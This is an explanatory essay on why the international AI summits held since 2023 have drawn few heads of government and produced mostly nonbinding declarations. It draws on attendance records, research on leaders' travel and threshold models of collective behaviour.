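# Why AI summits have struggled to bring heads of government together and bind them to commitments

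## The AI summits since 2023: who came and what was signed

The AI summits are international meetings on advanced artificial intelligence. The first took place at Bletchley Park, north of London, in November 2023. Governments met again in Seoul in May 2024, in Paris in February 2025 and in New Delhi in February 2026, and the next meeting is due in Geneva in June 2027. Presidents and prime ministers attend alongside ministers, company executives and researchers. Every meeting so far has produced at least one declaration, a political statement that countries endorse but that has no legal force.

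In diplomatic usage, a summit is a meeting of leaders, meaning heads of state or government. Vice-presidents and foreign ministers don't count as leaders in this sense. A minister usually speaks for one department, works from instructions and has to consult the capital when something unexpected comes up. A leader can overrule departments, trade a concession on one subject for a gain on another, and commit the whole government on the spot. Leaders also use summits for private side meetings, which may have nothing to do with the official subject. When Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, came to Bletchley Park, she and her British host, Rishi Sunak, discussed the Middle East and migration, according to the Italian government's *President Meloni meets with Prime Minister Sunak at AI Safety Summit* (2023).

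AI summits have combined a leaders' session, reserved for heads of state and government or their stand-ins, with meetings for ministers and experts. In Paris, according to the French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit*, the first day was an open forum and the second was for the leaders.

Most of the drafting happens before a summit. Each leader appoints a personal representative, known as a sherpa. Sherpas and their staff exchange drafts and strike out what their governments cannot accept, so that the leaders face few open points or none. Bloomberg's *Sunak's AI Guest List Risks Falling Short as Leaders Hold Back* (2023) reported that officials aimed to settle the wording of the Bletchley declaration by 25 October, a week before the summit. Britain published the declaration on the first day of the summit, the day before the leaders' session.

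Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thought it might have been a mistake to call the Bletchley meeting a summit. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he described it as "more a conference than a summit". To Europeans, he wrote, the word "summit" can suggest exhausted leaders arguing over a text until four in the morning and emerging with something legally binding.

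### Why Britain called the first one

Sunak agreed with the US president, Joe Biden, in June 2023 that Britain would host an international meeting on the risks and regulation of AI, according to Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). The government chose Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. According to a notice published by Bletchley Park, governments would use the summit to examine AI's dangers, above all those of frontier systems, and to look for ways of reducing them together. Frontier AI means general-purpose systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the best existing ones. Ministers expected considerably more powerful models within a year and thought they had little time to act.

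Britain published five objectives for the summit in September 2023, and the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) repeats them. Britain wanted a shared understanding of frontier risks, a process for further international work, a view of what individual companies should do, some areas for joint research, and a demonstration of AI's good uses. Ministers, scientists and executives could have met all five objectives without heads of government or binding rules.

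Sunak's second aim did depend on presidents attending. He hoped to bring the leaders of the most powerful nations together with the people running AI companies, and to put Britain at the front of a new field of regulation. Anand Menon, who directs the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, told Bloomberg that the event was about "Sunak appearing as a world leader", and so "it does matter who turns up". LBC's *Who is and is not coming to the AI Safety Summit?* (2023) noted that by the eve of the meeting much of the attention was on the guest list, with Biden and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, both staying away.

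### Who came

The table compares the four meetings. It covers the Group of Seven (G7) rich democracies, China and India. "Below leader" means the country's leader did not attend; a dash means the head of the delegation is unidentified.

| | Bletchley Park | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 1–2 November 2023 | 21–22 May 2024 | 10–11 February 2025 | 16–20 February 2026 |
| Countries | 28, plus the EU | 10, plus the EU (leaders); 27, plus the EU (ministers) | Over 100 | About 118 |
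| Leaders in person, host included | 2 | Host only; at least 7 more by video | "Dozens" | Roughly 12 to 18 |
| United States | Vice-president | Vice-president (video) | Vice-president | White House science director |
| United Kingdom | Prime minister (host) | Prime minister (video, co-host) | Below leader | Below leader |
| France | Minister | President (video) | President (host) | President |
| Germany | Minister | Chancellor (video) | Chancellor | Below leader |
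| Italy | Prime minister | Prime minister (video) | — | Below leader |
| Canada | Minister (expected) | Prime minister (video) | Prime minister | Below leader |
| Japan | — | Prime minister (video) | — | Below leader |
| China | Vice-minister | Not in leaders' session | Vice-premier | Below leader |
| India | — | Minister | Prime minister (co-chair) | Prime minister (host) |
| Text | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul Declaration; Seoul Ministerial Statement | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact |
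| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in 2024 | 10 countries and the EU; 27 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 86 countries and 2 organisations; 3 more countries within days |

The familiar figure of 28 countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit fits both the list of confirmed attendees and the list of signatories, but the two lists differ slightly. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), dated the day before the meeting, lists 27 confirmed governments besides the host, including New Zealand but not Chile. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), also published by the UK government, includes Chile among its 28 signatory countries but not New Zealand, which joined the following October.

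The best evidence of which leaders attended Bletchley is the official group photograph from the second day. AFP's *Political and tech leaders tackle AI safety at inaugural summit* (2023) names eight people in it. Two of them, Sunak and Meloni, were heads of government. The others were the US vice-president, Kamala Harris; ministers from France, Germany and Australia; the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen; and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres. Press counts of "leaders" often include von der Leyen and Guterres, though they lead institutions rather than states. Lists drawn up in advance can be wrong. Bloomberg had expected Germany to send its digital minister, but the photograph shows its economy minister, Robert Habeck.

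The leaders' session at the Seoul summit was held by video, so its turnout is hard to compare with that of the other summits. The Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon* reports that six of the seven G7 leaders joined, as did Singapore's prime minister, and that Harris again represented the United States. President Yoon Suk Yeol chaired from a state guesthouse in Seoul, with Sunak as co-chair. Far more leaders took part than at Bletchley, but a video call takes a leader an evening, while a visit to Korea takes days.

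Reports on Seoul also differ on its size. In *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024), CSIS, a Washington think tank, wrote that the leaders' session convened the same governments as Bletchley. But the official text, in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists only ten countries and the EU. The same document lists 27 countries and the EU for the ministers' day, while the Philippine News Agency's *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI* counted representatives from only 19 countries. Some governments may have endorsed the statement without attending, or the agency may have miscounted. The official lists are the safer guide, at least to who signed.

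The meetings then became much larger. Bletchley had about 150 participants by the chair's count. Paris had more than 1,000, from over 100 countries, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. The New Delhi organisers registered over 250,000 people. There seems to be no agreed count of the leaders in Paris. CSIS wrote of several dozen heads of state, and Agence Europe's *At Paris AI Summit, France calls on EU to "simplify procedures"* of "dozens of heads of State and government". USISPF's *Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), a briefing from a US–India business forum, lists the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, and the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau, among the key attendees. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, co-chaired the summit with Macron.

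The figure that most needs correcting is New Delhi's "over 20" leaders. Two days before the opening, India's foreign ministry issued a list of twenty "world leaders", which the High Commission of India in Colombo's *World Leaders at the India-AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reproduces. The list included the crown prince of Abu Dhabi and the vice-president of Seychelles, and Bolivia was also sending a vice-president (Greater Kashmir, 2026). That leaves at most seventeen heads of state or government. Yet StratNews Global's *New Delhi Rolls Out Red Carpet For Largest Global Meet On AI* (2026) reported that 22 heads of state and government were expected, and Jett and Perlo (2026), in the NBC News report *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*, counted at least 20 in attendance.

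At least twelve heads of state or government attended, including Modi. Capital FM's *Modi hosts global leaders as India AI Impact Summit opens* (2026) names nine whom he received, from Spain, Slovakia, Kazakhstan, Finland, Sri Lanka, Estonia, Mauritius, Bhutan and the Netherlands. Jett and Perlo add Macron and Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. The official list allows for eighteen. Someone not on the list may have come, but "over 20" almost certainly includes deputies and princes.

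Even the low estimate is six times Bletchley's two. But the trend is different among the countries with the strongest AI industries. No American president has attended any of the four meetings, in person or by video. The vice-president represented the United States at Bletchley, in Seoul's video session and in Paris, and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, did so in New Delhi. China sent a vice-minister, Wu Zhaohui, to Bletchley, and its highest representative so far has been a vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, in Paris. According to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, one participant in New Delhi described Chinese participation as "almost nonexistent", in a week that overlapped with the Chinese New Year.

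Fewer G7 leaders are attending too. Macron was the only one on India's list. Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, had already missed the Paris summit (eWeek, *4 Crucial Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit*), which took place fifteen months after his predecessor founded the series. Attendees told Jett and Perlo that the New Delhi summit was open to far more people than earlier ones but had fewer of the top government and business figures who make policy.

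### Who signed

Counts of the Paris statement's signatories differ. News outlets, including AL24 News in *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025), which cited the French presidency, reported that 61 countries had signed. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 60 signatories, made up of 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. CSIS more cautiously called the 61 "countries and regional blocs". The American and British governments declined to sign.

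Headlines similarly inflated India's numbers, reporting that 88 countries had endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister in charge, gave the breakdown as 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within days, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), bringing the total to 91, of which 89 were countries. All the G7 members endorsed the declaration, including those whose leaders had not attended the summit.

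The number of signatures has roughly tripled since 2023, but the United States and China, which build most of the frontier systems, have signed the same text only twice. The United States signed at Bletchley, Seoul and New Delhi, and China signed at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi. Neither of the texts they both signed obliged them to do anything specific. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the New Delhi text as a nonbinding agreement built around broad principles. It came out late on a Saturday, a day after most people expected it, at the end of a week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

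Some specific promises about risk have come out of the summits, but from smaller groups. On the second day at Bletchley, a group of governments and companies agreed that states would test the next generation of models before release. China attended the first day, but Britain did not invite it to the more sensitive talks on the second, according to an AFP report carried by eNCA. In Seoul, companies made voluntary commitments on frontier safety, which no court or regulator enforces. Ministers said they would work with others to identify the level of risk at which a model becomes too dangerous without further safeguards, with proposals to follow before the Paris summit. China signed neither Seoul text. In New Delhi, where the United States and China were both among the endorsers, the two voluntary commitments that Jett and Perlo describe concerned data on AI's economic effects and the performance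 of models in different languages.

Four summits are too few to establish a general rule, and the hosts changed both the topic and the guest list from one to the next. A host can attract many presidents and prime ministers, as France and India did. But no host has brought the leaders of the United States and China into the same session, or persuaded both governments to sign a specific promise about the dangers of frontier AI.

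### Did Bletchley need the leaders?

One can reasonably argue that the absences at Bletchley did not matter. The British government did so first, telling Parliament a week later that "an unprecedented range of attendees" had agreed "a raft of measures" (UK Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative on AI, called it "remarkable" to have achieved so much in ten weeks, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit Day one*. Both had an obvious interest in saying so, so the verdicts of two outsiders deserve more weight.

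Martin, who attended the first day, conceded most of the complaints. He wrote that the declaration was thin on detail, as was the agreement on testing between what he called "a western subset" of the governments and American technology companies. But he thought nothing would have happened otherwise, since no other country was planning a better summit. He pointed out that the internet's designers never held such a conversation about security, and that everyone now lives with the results. China's attendance, at whatever rank, mattered more to him than that of heads of government because, in his view, no rules could be truly global without Beijing's signature. He also valued the promise of further meetings in Korea and France because bureaucracies, including those of large companies, work to deadlines.

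In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a London think tank that studies how British government works, focused more on the summit's results. He listed an agreement on testing models and a permanent British AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced systems and studies their risks. The other results were an international advisory panel, a scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the announcement of future summits. Gill judged that two weeks earlier this package would have looked like "the upper end of plausible outcomes". He counted the attendance of Harris and von der Leyen as a success and said little about who had sent them.

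Both arguments are sound but limited. Britain founded a testing institute and commissioned a scientific report, neither of which required foreign presidents to attend. Gill also acknowledged that the hosts had been lucky. Key delegates had confirmed very late, and other countries had "humoured as much as embraced" Britain's ambition to lead. He doubted that they would do so again.

But Martin and Gill were judging Bletchley within days of the event, against low expectations and on what it had set out to do. It put off the harder questions. According to the UK government's summary, several participants said that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal or regulatory basis, and others suggested that developers might sometimes have to prove a model safe before deploying it. The participants agreed to return to these ideas at the summits in Korea and France. Ministers and scientists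 can raise such proposals but usually cannot commit their governments to them, so the absence of leaders began to matter here. Having leaders present did not guarantee commitments either. Dozens of them attended the Paris summit, where the signatories thanked Bletchley and Seoul for their work on safety and wrote that "we note the voluntary commitments launched there".

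## How a head of government decides whether to go

The host of an AI summit is asking leaders for time that other meetings have mostly filled. *When Heads of Government and State (HOGS) Fly* (Moyer, Meisel and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Country and Organizational Leader Travel (COLT) dataset, which lists 78,641 foreign trips by the leaders of 212 countries and territories between 1990 and 2023. It follows one person per country, either the president or the prime minister, depending on who runs foreign policy. The average leader made 10.9 trips a year, of which about 6.2 were ordinary visits to another country and 4.7 were to multilateral events. Regular meetings, such as the UN General Assembly and those of the EU, NATO and the African Union, probably account for most of the 4.7, so a leader who adds a new summit may have to drop something else.

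Leaders travel more than they used to. *We tracked every overseas trip by world leaders* (McKee and Meisel, 2025) gives worldwide averages of 1,508 trips a year in the 1990s and 2,734 since 2010. (Its total of more than 100,000 trips is hard to reconcile with those averages, since the 2000s alone would have to supply about 44,000. The journal article's total of 78,641 fits much better.) But most trips stay within the leader's own region, and Moyer and colleagues found that leaders make substantially fewer trips to more distant countries. A European prime minister gives up more to attend a summit in New Delhi than one in Paris. Distance discourages attendance but doesn't prevent it. Of the eleven foreign leaders whom press reports place in New Delhi in 2026, six came from Europe.

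### What a leader gains and gives up

A leader who turns down an invitation usually sends a vice-president or minister, who can take the country's seat, deliver its speech and endorse the declaration. So the leader's staff have to ask what the leader would add that a deputy could not.

The leader may not add much to the text. Sherpas settle most of it in advance, and a leader can break a deadlock only if one remains. Leaders may not help the discussion either. Political scientists compared speeches at the UN General Assembly, using data on almost 10,000 national representatives from 1946 to 2019. They found that leaders strayed further from the session's agenda than ministers and diplomats did, spoke more plainly, and talked more about themselves.

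Publicity is a more likely motive. Rider and Ostrander (2019) mention in *Presidents Abroad* that some scholars of the American presidency think trips abroad raise approval ratings. A leader who talks about AI beside other leaders and famous executives can seem to be shaping the future, which is hard to do at a routine trade meeting.

Side meetings can justify a trip even if the official subject bores the leader. The Institute for Security Studies' *Going nowhere slowly at the UN General Assembly’s annual debate* reports more than 2,000 registered bilateral meetings around one General Assembly. A small summit offers far fewer. At Bletchley, the only other head of government Meloni could meet was her host.

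Leaders also cannot count on a large gathering to produce the meetings they expect. Before flying to New York in September 2019, Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, announced that he would meet Donald Trump there. Days into the visit, the meeting had not happened. Erdoğan had a seat at Trump's lunch table, but the Turkish press reported that he moved to another table when he saw Egypt's president, Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, sitting there too.

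A leader may also go in the hope of securing an investment, or of pleasing the host and getting a favour in return later. Both are easier in person than through a deputy.

Every leader has to give up time to get these gains. Rider and Ostrander studied more than 750 foreign trips by US presidents over a century. They describe personal diplomacy as work that a president cannot delegate, so the president's own time limits how much of it gets done. They found that the political situation at home affected how readily presidents travelled, as one would expect if time is scarce. Lee and Kim (2024), in *Travel to allies or adversaries?*, treated visits by senior American officials between 1950 and 2010 as shares of a fixed total, so that more attention to one country means less for the others.

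Political opponents may also criticize a leader for going. In 1995 Bill Clinton's critics complained that a president who was supposed to focus on domestic affairs kept leaving to meet foreign leaders. A prime minister with a thin majority or a difficult vote coming up has more to fear from such criticism than one who has just won an election.

A leader may also stay away to avoid being associated with the other attendees or with the summit's outcome. During the Egyptian protests of early 2011, Barack Obama and his secretary of state did not meet President Hosni Mubarak themselves but sent a former ambassador who had been out of government for more than a decade. Malis and Smith (2020), in *State Visits and Leader Survival*, think the aim was to pass on American views without seeming to prop up a government that was about to fall. Sending a deputy to a summit gives a leader similar protection.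 If the text turns out weak, or the leader's own government refuses to sign it, there are no photographs of the leader at the event.

Finally, a leader who attends a summit lends prestige to the host. Several governments want a reputation for leading on AI, so a leader from one of them who attends another's summit helps a competitor build that reputation. The prestige matters little between friendly countries with different ambitions.

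### When the trip is worth it

A simple piece of arithmetic shows how these gains and costs combine. Malis and Smith use a version of it for visits between two leaders, where the visitor gains only if the other leader stays in office long enough to return the favour. For a summit, the gain depends on the meeting going well. Let p be the chance of that, as the leader sees it. Let g be what the leader would then gain beyond what a deputy could have gained, and c the cost of the time, which the leader pays in any case. Let e be the embarrassment if the summit goes badly. The trip is worthwhile when

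p × g − (1 − p) × e > c

which rearranges to

p > (c + e) / (g + e).

With invented values of 10 for the gain, 3 for the time and 4 for the embarrassment, the leader should go only if the chance of success is above (3 + 4)/(10 + 4), or 50%. Without any risk of embarrassment, a 30% chance would be enough. If the time is worth more than the gain, even guaranteed success would not justify the trip.

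A host can influence each of these quantities. A promised side meeting raises the gain from attending, and a video link, like the one in Seoul, reduces the time a leader must give up. Agreeing the text early reduces the risk of embarrassment. No one can put real numbers on these quantities for a particular leader, but research on leaders' travel gives some idea of which are large.

### What research on leaders' travel shows

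In *The Diplomatic Core*, Lebovic and Saunders (2016) asked how much choice American leaders have about where they travel. They collected the foreign visits of presidents and secretaries of state from 1946 to 2010, across twelve presidencies, and tested what predicted them. In their account, strategic interests leave a president the least discretion, diplomatic routine leaves more, and domestic politics leaves the most. They found that the visits followed a fairly stable set of national interests and routines, with some influence from domestic politics but little sign that crises changed the pattern. They also found that presidents tended to follow their secretaries of state to a country more than secretaries followed presidents.

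If that holds for other countries, the host of a new summit is at a disadvantage, because leaders do not yet attend it routinely. Few governments in 2023 would have counted AI among the security interests that oblige a leader to travel, so Bletchley was among the trips a leader could most easily skip for domestic business. This inference is tentative, because the study covers a single country. As Moyer and colleagues point out, Lebovic and Saunders also left out trips that a president made only for a multilateral meeting, a category that includes AI summits.

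The UN General Assembly is a better comparison, since it is multilateral and a leader can skip it. Its designers meant it for ministers and diplomats, and few heads of government spoke there during the first several decades, apart from a burst in 1960. After two special summits in New York attracted record numbers in 2000 and 2005, leaders began coming to ordinary sessions too, and since 2014 they have made up more than half of the speakers. In 2025, 189 countries took part and 124 of them, about two-thirds, sent heads of state (Mishra, 2025, *‘Hot debates about hot topics’, a strength not a weakness*). At the AI summit in New Delhi, 12 to 18 leaders came from roughly 118 participating countries, or 10–15%.

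Leaders can get into the habit of attending an optional meeting, but at the General Assembly this took more than half a century, and the AI summits have been running for less than three years.

The General Assembly also provides better evidence than travel records do, because every country has a speaking slot every year and researchers can see who stayed away as well as who came. Records such as COLT contain only the trips that leaders made, and nobody has a list of the invitations they refused. Political scientists who studied the Assembly's speakers argue that leaders go mainly for prestige, because the benefits of multilateral cooperation arrive slowly and are spread too widely to win votes. They see prestige as a luxury that leaders pursue when conditions at home allow. In democracies, this depends on whether a term is ending and whether the legislature is deadlocked, and in autocracies,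 on how well established the regime's institutions are. Leaders also find an appearance more attractive when other leaders attend.

Money seems to matter less than one might think. If poor countries were trying to save on travel, they would rely on their UN ambassadors, who already live in New York. But the ambassadors' share of the speeches has stayed fairly steady since the 1970s, and leaders have mostly replaced foreign ministers, who would also have had to fly in. A country's size didn't predict much either, although some very small states, such as Samoa and Nauru, send their leaders unusually often.

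These findings fit the AI summits reasonably well, with one large reservation. A leader can speak at the General Assembly and leave without endorsing anything, but a leader who disagrees with an AI summit's declaration has to refuse publicly to endorse it. The General Assembly studies cannot show how many leaders this deters from attending.

### What a side meeting is worth

Malis and Smith tried to measure how much leaders benefit from meeting a powerful counterpart. They matched State Department records of visits that US presidents and foreign leaders made to each other from 1960 to 2013 with records of when leaders lost office. Their main sample contains 1,156 leaders and 6,023 leader-years (one leader in one year), and includes 955 cases in which a leader lost office. They then estimated the hazard, the risk that a leader still in office will lose it in the coming period, adjusting for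 factors including economic growth, elections, protests, the leader's age, trade with America and American aid.

A meeting with the president was associated with a 51–70% lower risk of losing office, depending on the type of visit and the statistical model. According to Malis and Smith, the meeting works as a signal. Rivals who see the president spend a day on a leader infer that the leader will stay in office for a while, because a president's time is valuable and intelligence agencies keep the White House well informed. Some rivals then decide not to mount a challenge.

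Some of the association must come from selection, as Malis and Smith accept, because presidents prefer to meet leaders who look secure. They reply that the association is stronger where strikes, protests or purges took place the year before. If presidents were only choosing leaders likely to survive, the association should be weaker in unstable countries, where survival is hardest to predict. This is a fair argument that visits have a real effect, but it doesn't show how large the effect is. By Malis and Smith's coefficients, a visit from the president goes with a risk about 76% lower in an ordinary year and about 42% lower in an election year, although the difference is only marginally significant.

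Leaders behave as if such meetings have value. In 2011 Gabon cast a crucial vote for the UN resolution that authorised military intervention in Libya. According to Malis and Smith, Obama rewarded Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, with a visit to the White House.

No AI summit has offered leaders a chance to meet the American president, because no American president has attended one. The study does not cover meetings with vice-presidents, and a short conversation with one in a corridor probably sends a much weaker signal. When the president stays away, the host may also lose other leaders who would have come to see him.

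The economic gains from a visit look smaller. Moyer and colleagues analysed trade between pairs of countries, comparing each pair with itself in other years to control for lasting friendships. One extra trip that included a meeting between the two leaders was associated with 1.2–1.3% more trade in goods the following year, while having an embassy was associated with about 16% more. Between countries that were not major powers, the link with visits disappeared. More trade also predicted more visits, and tests of which came first supported neither explanation. The figures exclude investment, so a leader might still secure a data centre at an AI summit, but they give little reason to expect a trip to pay for itself in trade.

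Goodwill between leaders shows up more clearly in the data. By the same study's coefficients, each visit that included a face-to-face meeting with the host leader was associated with about 26% more trips in the opposite direction the next year. Leaders seem to return the favour of an appearance, though attending a summit may earn less gratitude because the host has to share it among all the guests.

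### Why attendance feeds on itself

Leaders judge whether a summit will go well partly by who else is going. Other leaders attract press coverage, provide opportunities for side meetings, and make the event less likely to look like a failure. Each leader therefore has a reason to wait for the others to accept.

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter worked out what happens when people decide whether to act based on how many others do. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act first, the point at which the benefits of joining begin to exceed the costs. Granovetter showed that the final turnout can be predicted from the list of thresholds, and that a tiny change in the list can produce a very different turnout.

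The table gives two versions of a summit with six possible guests. The numbers are invented.

| Leader | Others needed, version 1 | Comes? | Others needed, version 2 | Comes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | Yes | 0 | Yes |
| B | 1 | Yes | 2 | No |
| C | 2 | Yes | 2 | No |
| D | 3 | Yes | 3 | No |
| E | 4 | Yes | 4 | No |
| F | 5 | Yes | 5 | No |

In version 1, A accepts without waiting for anyone. B needs one other leader to accept first, so B accepts after A. C needs two, so C accepts next, and so on until all six have accepted. In version 2, B is slightly more cautious and needs two others. A still accepts, but B and C are each waiting for a second leader to accept, so only A attends.

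The six leaders are almost equally keen in both versions, with an average threshold of 2.5 in the first and 2.67 in the second. Granovetter made the same point with 100 people whose thresholds run from 0 to 99. All 100 join in, but if the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only the person with a threshold of 0 would. A host with a single acceptance therefore cannot tell whether the other leaders are indifferent or whether one leader's slightly higher threshold kept the rest from accepting.

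A host can sometimes repair the break with one favour to the right leader. If the host in version 2 wins C over with a private meeting, C will come whatever the others do. A and C make two, which is enough for B. D then sees three leaders attending, E sees four and F sees five, so everyone comes.

The same process runs in reverse when a leader cancels. Suppose all six have accepted in version 1 and B drops out because of a crisis at home. F now sees only four others and withdraws. E then sees only three and withdraws too, followed by D and C. This makes late confirmations, like those before Bletchley, dangerous for a host.

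Leaders' expectations about who else will attend also matter. If all six leaders in version 2 believed from the start that everyone was coming, each would expect five others, which is enough to persuade even the most reluctant, so all six would attend. A host therefore has a practical reason to publish an optimistic guest list, though India's list for New Delhi came out too late to change many travel plans.

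The General Assembly research supports the model's assumption that leaders attract other leaders. But leaders might also come in the same year because the subject is important or a crisis is under way, and the two explanations are hard to separate. The model also counts all guests equally, but a prime minister may care about only two or three of them. A larger crowd also has drawbacks, because each extra leader leaves the others less time to speak and less time with the host. Some leaders have no threshold, because they would lose more than they gained by going even if every other leader attended. Keir Starmer may have been one of them in February 2025.

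### Starmer and the Paris summit

The Guardian's *Keir Starmer opts not to attend international AI summit in Paris* (2025) reported the decision on 5 February, five days before the summit opened. Officials said the prime minister would concentrate on his domestic agenda. Critics had previously accused him of taking too many foreign trips. He planned to spend the summit's first day on a visit about housing in the UK, ahead of a House of Commons vote on the government's immigration bill.

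The invitation should have been easy for Starmer to accept. Paris is a short journey from London, and Macron, Modi and the new American vice-president, JD Vance, were all going, so he was not waiting for another leader to commit first. The subject also suited him. The month before, he had launched an AI action plan and given a speech predicting that Britain would be one of the great AI superpowers. The French wanted to discuss clean power for AI and AI's effects on jobs, which were much closer to his interests than the catastrophic risks that had dominated Bletchley.

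The Guardian listed what he stood to lose. He risked upsetting Macron and Modi, the co-hosts, whose goodwill matters to Britain on many subjects besides AI. He would also miss a chance to talk to people close to Donald Trump, who had returned to office only two weeks earlier. Vance would be there, and people in the industry thought Elon Musk might be too.

After Starmer stayed at home, Alan Mak, the opposition Conservatives' science spokesman, accused him of "spurning this important summit" and threatening the legacy of Bletchley. That complaint was unlikely to trouble many voters. More might have objected to pictures of the prime minister in Paris during an argument about housing and immigration. In the terms of the formula, the journey would have taken little time, but being away then carried a high political risk. A minister could carry Britain's message on AI, so Starmer mostly gave up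 the side meetings, which he could hope to arrange on another occasion.

The official explanation may be incomplete. Almost any government will cite "domestic priorities" when its leader declines an invitation, because the phrase offends nobody. Starmer's government ended up refusing to sign the Paris statement, and if he had attended, he would have had to reject Macron's text as Macron's guest. His absence made the refusal less awkward, though nothing in the reporting shows that he foresaw this.

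Other leaders attended despite domestic problems. Olaf Scholz went to Paris less than two weeks before a German general election. Justin Trudeau had announced in January that he would resign as Canada's prime minister. A leader near the end of their time in office may have less to lose from a trip abroad, which could explain Trudeau's attendance but not that of Scholz, who was seeking re-election. Pressure at home makes attending politically riskier but doesn't determine whether a leader goes, because leaders differ in how much risk they will accept.

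It is hard to say how much Starmer's decision to stay away hurt Britain. Dozens of leaders still attended, so he was not the equivalent of leader B in the table. But the country that founded the series had treated its third meeting as optional, which may have made it easier for others to do the same.

### Why hosts see it differently

The host of a summit does not have to travel, gets publicity even if the agreed text is weak, and benefits from each additional guest. Guests have to share the attention with one another. A host can therefore sincerely believe that a summit deserves everyone's time and still misjudge how it looks to leaders abroad.

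Rishi Sunak had personal reasons to hold the Bletchley AI summit. Gill thought the effort that went into it suggested that Sunak was thinking about his legacy and perhaps his future, and noted speculation that he might later work in Silicon Valley. The summit also gave Sunak a chance to show that Britain outside the EU could offer something more flexible than European rules. Television stories about driverless cars and possible cures for cancer gave it the hopeful tone he wanted.

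Yet Gill doubted that many voters would notice. He also pointed to the risks Sunak had taken. The United States announced its own safety institute that same week, which could have made the British effort look lightweight. And Sunak ended the summit by interviewing Musk on Musk's social network, in a manner Gill found oddly deferential. The gains on Sunak's list would have meant little to a foreign leader, because attending Bletchley would have improved Sunak's legacy rather than their own.

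Macron's motives were more commercial. A spokesperson for the French presidency told The Guardian that Macron wanted "a kind of AI version of Choose France", the annual event at which France courts large foreign companies. He had called mastery of AI an "existential challenge" for the country, and people in Paris saw the summit as a test of his influence abroad. Even if presidents stayed away, investors might come and give him investments to announce. But the same commercial aim could put off other leaders, who might reasonably not want to help advertise France to companies that their own countries also want to attract.

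Sunak and Macron had themselves both missed the UN General Assembly in September 2023, only weeks before Bletchley. Sunak was therefore asking other leaders to make time for a new event just after missing a long-established one himself.

A host can get around the problem by sharing the rewards of hosting with a guest. Macron made Modi co-chair in Paris, so Modi appeared there as a joint organiser. India held the next summit a year later, and Macron attended.

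## Deciding whom to invite, and bringing in the United States and China

A host controls few of the things that leaders want from a summit, but it does control the guest list, which determines whom they can meet on the sidelines and how many people will share the attention. Britain planned for about 100 people at Bletchley Park, and about 150 came. France decided to "go big", as CSIS put it, and brought more than 1,000 to Paris.

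The organisers planned a meeting for ministers, whatever Sunak hoped for. A month before the summit, Matt Clifford, who led the British preparations with Jonathan Black, a former deputy national security adviser, said the hundred guests would be split roughly equally between cabinet ministers, heads of companies building frontier AI, academics and civil society, according to DIGIT. He did not mention presidents, who rarely travel without many aides. The split left about 25 places for governments, or one for each country that came.

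UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023) reported that the organisers attributed the limit to the small venue and their wish for a tightly focused discussion rather than something like COP, the annual UN climate conference. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, told UKTN that the lack of space was a "downside of Bletchley Park" but had forced his department to be disciplined about the guests and the agenda.

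### A small meeting or a large one

People usually speak more freely in a small room, especially if they trust everyone in it. Even the 28 countries at Bletchley were too many for that. Britain left China out of the most sensitive talks on the second day, and TechInformed reported that Chinese delegates also missed sessions on priorities for the next five years. The UN instead invited all 193 member states to Geneva in July 2026 for its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a private meeting later that month at which officials and experts discussed the result. Several thought the Geneva meeting a qualified success, but others found the discussion abstract.

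Keeping a meeting small makes it more candid but less legitimate. Alex Davies-Jones, then a shadow minister for the opposition Labour party, complained to PoliticsHome that Britain had excluded most of the experts and campaigners she dealt with. Her complaint was partly fair. The UK government's list does include groups that often criticise AI companies, such as the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, along with the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights. But most of the world's governments were left out. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has since made that objection in general terms, telling an audience in Shanghai in 2026 that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

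Inviting more governments also changes what the meeting is about. Before the Geneva dialogue, the UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, meaning help with the skills, computers and institutions that poorer countries lack. Most other groups put safety first. Each additional government therefore probably makes it harder for a host to focus the meeting on frontier risks.

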